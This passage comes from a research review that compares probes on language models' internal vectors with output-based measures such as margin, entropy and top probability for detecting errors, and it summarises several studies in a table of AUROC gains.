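The same six numbers did almost as well as the entire vector of 3,584 numbers, which reached 0.8292. Several of the six measure how closely the four options compete in the output. Competition between answers is therefore a useful error signal on this task, but most of its value is available without looking inside the model. The vector's gain over the six numbers may have nothing to do with competition, because the classifier could use anything in the vector. The gain also depended on the type of classifier. With a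 small neural network instead of logistic regression, it was only 0.0045 on Qwen's multiple-choice questions, with an interval that included zero.

### Why a strong detector can add little

In the recall task, Qwen's vector alone reached an AUROC of 0.94 but added only 0.0016 to the baseline, largely because the baseline had already reached 0.9889. Even a perfect detector could have added only 0.0111. The vector closed about 14% of this gap, and the proportion was similar elsewhere: 14% for Llama on recall, 16% for Qwen on multiple choice and 17% for Llama on multiple choice with the full response in the baseline. By this measure, the vectors helped about equally on both tasks.

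Most of the recall baseline's strength came from the identifier, since a classifier given only the identifier reached 0.9826. The classifier may have memorised which identifiers were false, because the same ones could appear in both the training and test answers, but Li and colleagues did not separate this from a general ability to recognise false identifiers. In another version of the task, they split the identifiers into five groups, tested on one group at a time and counted only errors within that group. The baseline fell to 0.8094 and the gain rose to 0.0285, almost the same as Qwen's gain on multiple choice, but the change in what counted as an error may explain part of this.

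A detector can also add little because it overlaps with the baseline. Suppose two signals are equally good and each follows a bell curve of the same width for right and for wrong answers. Let $d$ be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the signals within each group of answers. The best weighted sum of the two signals has a distance of

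$$d_{\text{both}} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a distance of 1.19. Adding an equally strong second signal raises the distance to 1.68 and the AUROC to 0.88 if the two signals are uncorrelated, but only to 1.22 and 0.81 if their correlation is 0.9.

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, combined probes on internal vectors with the probability of the chosen answer and tested four models on MMLU. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scores correlated with the output probability at about 0.92. The probability alone had an AUROC of 0.809, and their main method, which models how each layer changes the vector, raised this to 0.812.

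For Qwen3-8B, the same method raised the AUROC from 0.650 to 0.829. The gain was large because Qwen's top probability was an unusually poor guide to its errors, and the combined detector was only slightly better than Llama's. Dakhmouche and colleagues used no other output measure in this comparison, so it remains unclear how much of the gain the margin, the entropy or repeated samples could have provided. In the other two models, the AUROC rose from 0.743 to 0.770 and from 0.791 to 0.795, and the second gain was not significant.

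### Does the path through the layers help?

Accumulator models suggest that how an answer won might reveal more than the final state. Dakhmouche and colleagues offer an indirect test. For each layer, they fitted two linear models to predict how it changes the vector, one on questions the language model had answered correctly and one on questions it had answered incorrectly. If the second model predicts the change better in a new case, the layer is behaving as it usually does before an error. Compared with a probe on the raw values from the same layers, this description of the changes improved the combined AUROC by at most 0.0007 in any of the four language models. In DRIFT, adding vector differences to the vectors themselves had helped equally little.

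The closest direct test is *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo. It used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct next word through the layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and computed three measures from those ranks. Monotonicity is the share of steps at which the word's rank improves. Entry speed is the share of layers that remain when the word enters the top 100. Persistence is the share of layers in which the word is in the top ten.

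Suppose that in a model with 28 layers, the word's rank improves on 18 of 27 steps (0.67), the word enters the top 100 at layer 14 (0.50), and it spends seven layers in the top ten (0.25). With equal weights, the uncertainty score is 1 minus the average of these three numbers, or 0.53. Rathi also fitted the weights to the data, and persistence received most of the weight.

On 32,453 tokens of ordinary text, the fitted score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the top output probability. Rathi's score uses the correct word, so this comparison does not show that the path helps to detect errors. Under exact matching, a prediction is correct when the correct word ranks first in the last layer, so that final rank alone would separate right from wrong predictions perfectly. An AUROC of 0.815 is low for a method with access to that rank. Rathi did not test a version that follows the model's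 own leading candidates instead.

Rathi highlights words that rise only in the last quarter of the network. The model's predictions were wrong in 86% of these cases, even when synonyms counted as correct. The average output probability in these cases was only 0.035, compared with 0.166 for words that rose early, so it was already a strong warning sign. This counts against Rathi's argument that the final probabilities can't reveal this kind of failure.

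The output probability did much better than the path score (0.837 against 0.601) when it was between 0.4 and 0.6, the range where a second signal would be most useful. Rathi concludes that the path score should supplement the output probability rather than replace it. This is plausible, but Rathi did not measure how well the two work together.

### Rewritten questions and irrelevant details

Two other studies compare internal signals with strong output measures, but they predict how easily an answer changes, not whether it is wrong. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly, rewrote each in six ways, and tried to predict which rewritten versions the model would get wrong. Qwen3-32B got 193 of 2,394 wrong.

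The margin on the original question alone was a good predictor, with an AUROC of 0.869. The team then measured displacement, the distance between the vectors for the original and the rewritten question. Adding the displacement halfway through the network and its growth by the end raised the AUROC to 0.907. With measurements from layers 52 and 54 of 64, it reached 0.953, but the team had chosen those layers by checking which ones worked best on the same data. In Gemma 4 31B, the corresponding increase was from 0.787 to 0.910.

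These gains are larger than those of Li and colleagues, but the baseline doesn't use the model's output on the rewritten question. Measuring the displacement at layer 54 already requires running the rewritten question through most of the network, and ten more layers would produce the answer. Since the original answer was correct, any change of answer is an error, so comparing the two answers would find all the failures.

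The displacement measures also did worse on new material. Hu and colleagues applied the predictor, without retraining it, to rewritten questions from ReClor, a test of logical reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.956 for the original margin alone. A version that used the same measurements in a different form reached 0.978, but the team developed it after seeing the first result. All three figures are imprecise because there were only 15 failures.

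The size of a displacement does not show whether the vector moved towards a rival answer. The team tried one measure that takes rivals into account. For each rival, they used the vector halfway through the network to estimate how much the rewriting would reduce the right answer's lead, then divided this by the original lead. If the lead is 4 and the rewriting is expected to remove 1, the result is 0.25. A value above 1 means the rival is expected to win. The highest value over the three rivals had an AUROC of only 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the plain margin, and it almost never exceeded 1. This is a negative result for a measure designed to detect a rival about to overtake, though it may have failed because the estimate assumes that later layers respond in proportion to a small change.

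In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) studied how irrelevant details in physics problems affect a model's confidence in its answers. They used a computer algebra system to confirm that the details could not affect the correct answers. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct calculates the kinetic energy of an object in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. It gives the right answer, 36 joules, every time, but the log-probability of that answer falls by 1.03 between the first and last versions. The paper calls a problem sensitive if an irrelevant detail lowers the log-probability by at least 0.5.

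A probe on an internal vector predicted which of 135 problems were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier that used only the entropy of the output. The difference of 0.033 has an interval from -0.074 to +0.141. Because intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, distinguishing a difference of this size from zero would take around ten times as many problems. The probe also had an advantage because its layer was chosen as the best of 28.

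Mishra and colleagues also added the vector to a classifier that combined nine measures, most of them from the output. The AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 (interval -0.001 to +0.137). As in the multiple-choice experiment by Li and colleagues, the combined baseline did worse than its best single measure, here entropy, which makes the gain look larger. If Mishra and colleagues had compared the probe only with a classifier based on the problem's wording, they would have found an advantage of 0.11.

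### Long chains of reasoning

A model that reasons in writing outputs much more than its final probabilities. For *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 solutions from six open-weight reasoning models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained detectors on ten datasets and tested them on six others, which included questions from medicine, law and finance.

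| What the detector reads | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.603 |
| Statistics of the token scores | 0.639 |
| Internal vectors, best method | 0.659 |
| The text of the reasoning | 0.672 |

Internal vectors did better than token scores by only 0.020, which is smaller than the standard deviation across the six models (0.03 to 0.04). The best detector was a separate text-reading model with no access to the internal vectors. All the results are modest, probably in part because every test dataset was new to the detectors.

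Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested a group of detectors that followed how an estimate of correctness changed from one passage of reasoning to the next, which is close to tracking how evidence accumulates. The best of them reached 0.651, about the same as a simpler detector that used the sequence of vectors (0.653). The team did not combine internal vectors with token scores and text, so the experiment does not show whether these signals detect different errors.

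### The comparisons side by side

The table brings together the main comparisons. The last column concerns use after training, because every trained detector needs graded answers to learn from.

| Signal and study | What it predicts | Compared with | Change in AUROC | 95% interval | Measures competition? | Needs the right answer in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal vector, Li and colleagues | Invented identifiers | Five blocks of output and prompt information | +0.0016 (Qwen), +0.0040 (Llama) | 0.0006 to 0.0028, 0.0014 to 0.0075 | No | No |
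| Internal vector, Li and colleagues | Multiple-choice errors | The same, with Llama's full response | +0.0289 (Qwen), +0.0387 (Llama) | 0.0189 to 0.0389, 0.0264 to 0.0515 | No | No |
| Internal vector, Liang and colleagues | Errors on three datasets | Token probabilities and sampled meanings | -0.003 to +0.036 | – | No | No |
| Changes between layers, Dakhmouche and colleagues | Multiple-choice errors | Top probability | +0.003 to +0.179 | – | No | No |
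| Path of the correct word, Rathi | Wrong next words | Top probability, used separately | +0.037 | – | Partly | Yes |
| Displacement, Hu and colleagues | Answers that change after rewriting | Margin on the original question | +0.038 | – | No | Yes, to select the questions |
| Internal vector, Mishra and colleagues | Sensitivity to irrelevant details | Fitted entropy, used separately | +0.033 | -0.074 to +0.141 | No | No |
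| Internal vector, Mishra and colleagues | Sensitivity to irrelevant details | Nine combined measures | +0.067 | -0.001 to +0.137 | No | No |
| Vectors during reasoning, Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Wrong final answers | Token-score statistics, used separately | +0.020 | – | No | No |

None of these studies tests whether adding a layer-by-layer measure of competition between the model's own candidate answers improves on a full output baseline. The closest result is from TriLens, where a measure of disagreement between attention and the MLPs added almost nothing to a detector that already had the entropies. Rana's comparison of near misses also suggests that internal signals add little, since the output ranked the right answer about as well as the internal vectors did.

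Li and colleagues' multiple-choice task would suit the missing test because it has only four candidates. One could measure the gap between the model's chosen letter and its strongest rival at every layer, turn these gaps into a sixth score and check whether it improves on the other five. With 1,750 questions, Li and colleagues could measure Qwen's gain to within about 0.01, which is precise enough to detect a gain as large as the one from the whole vector. If a competition signature added only 0.001, as the disagreement measure did in TriLens, confirming it would take roughly 100 times as many questions.
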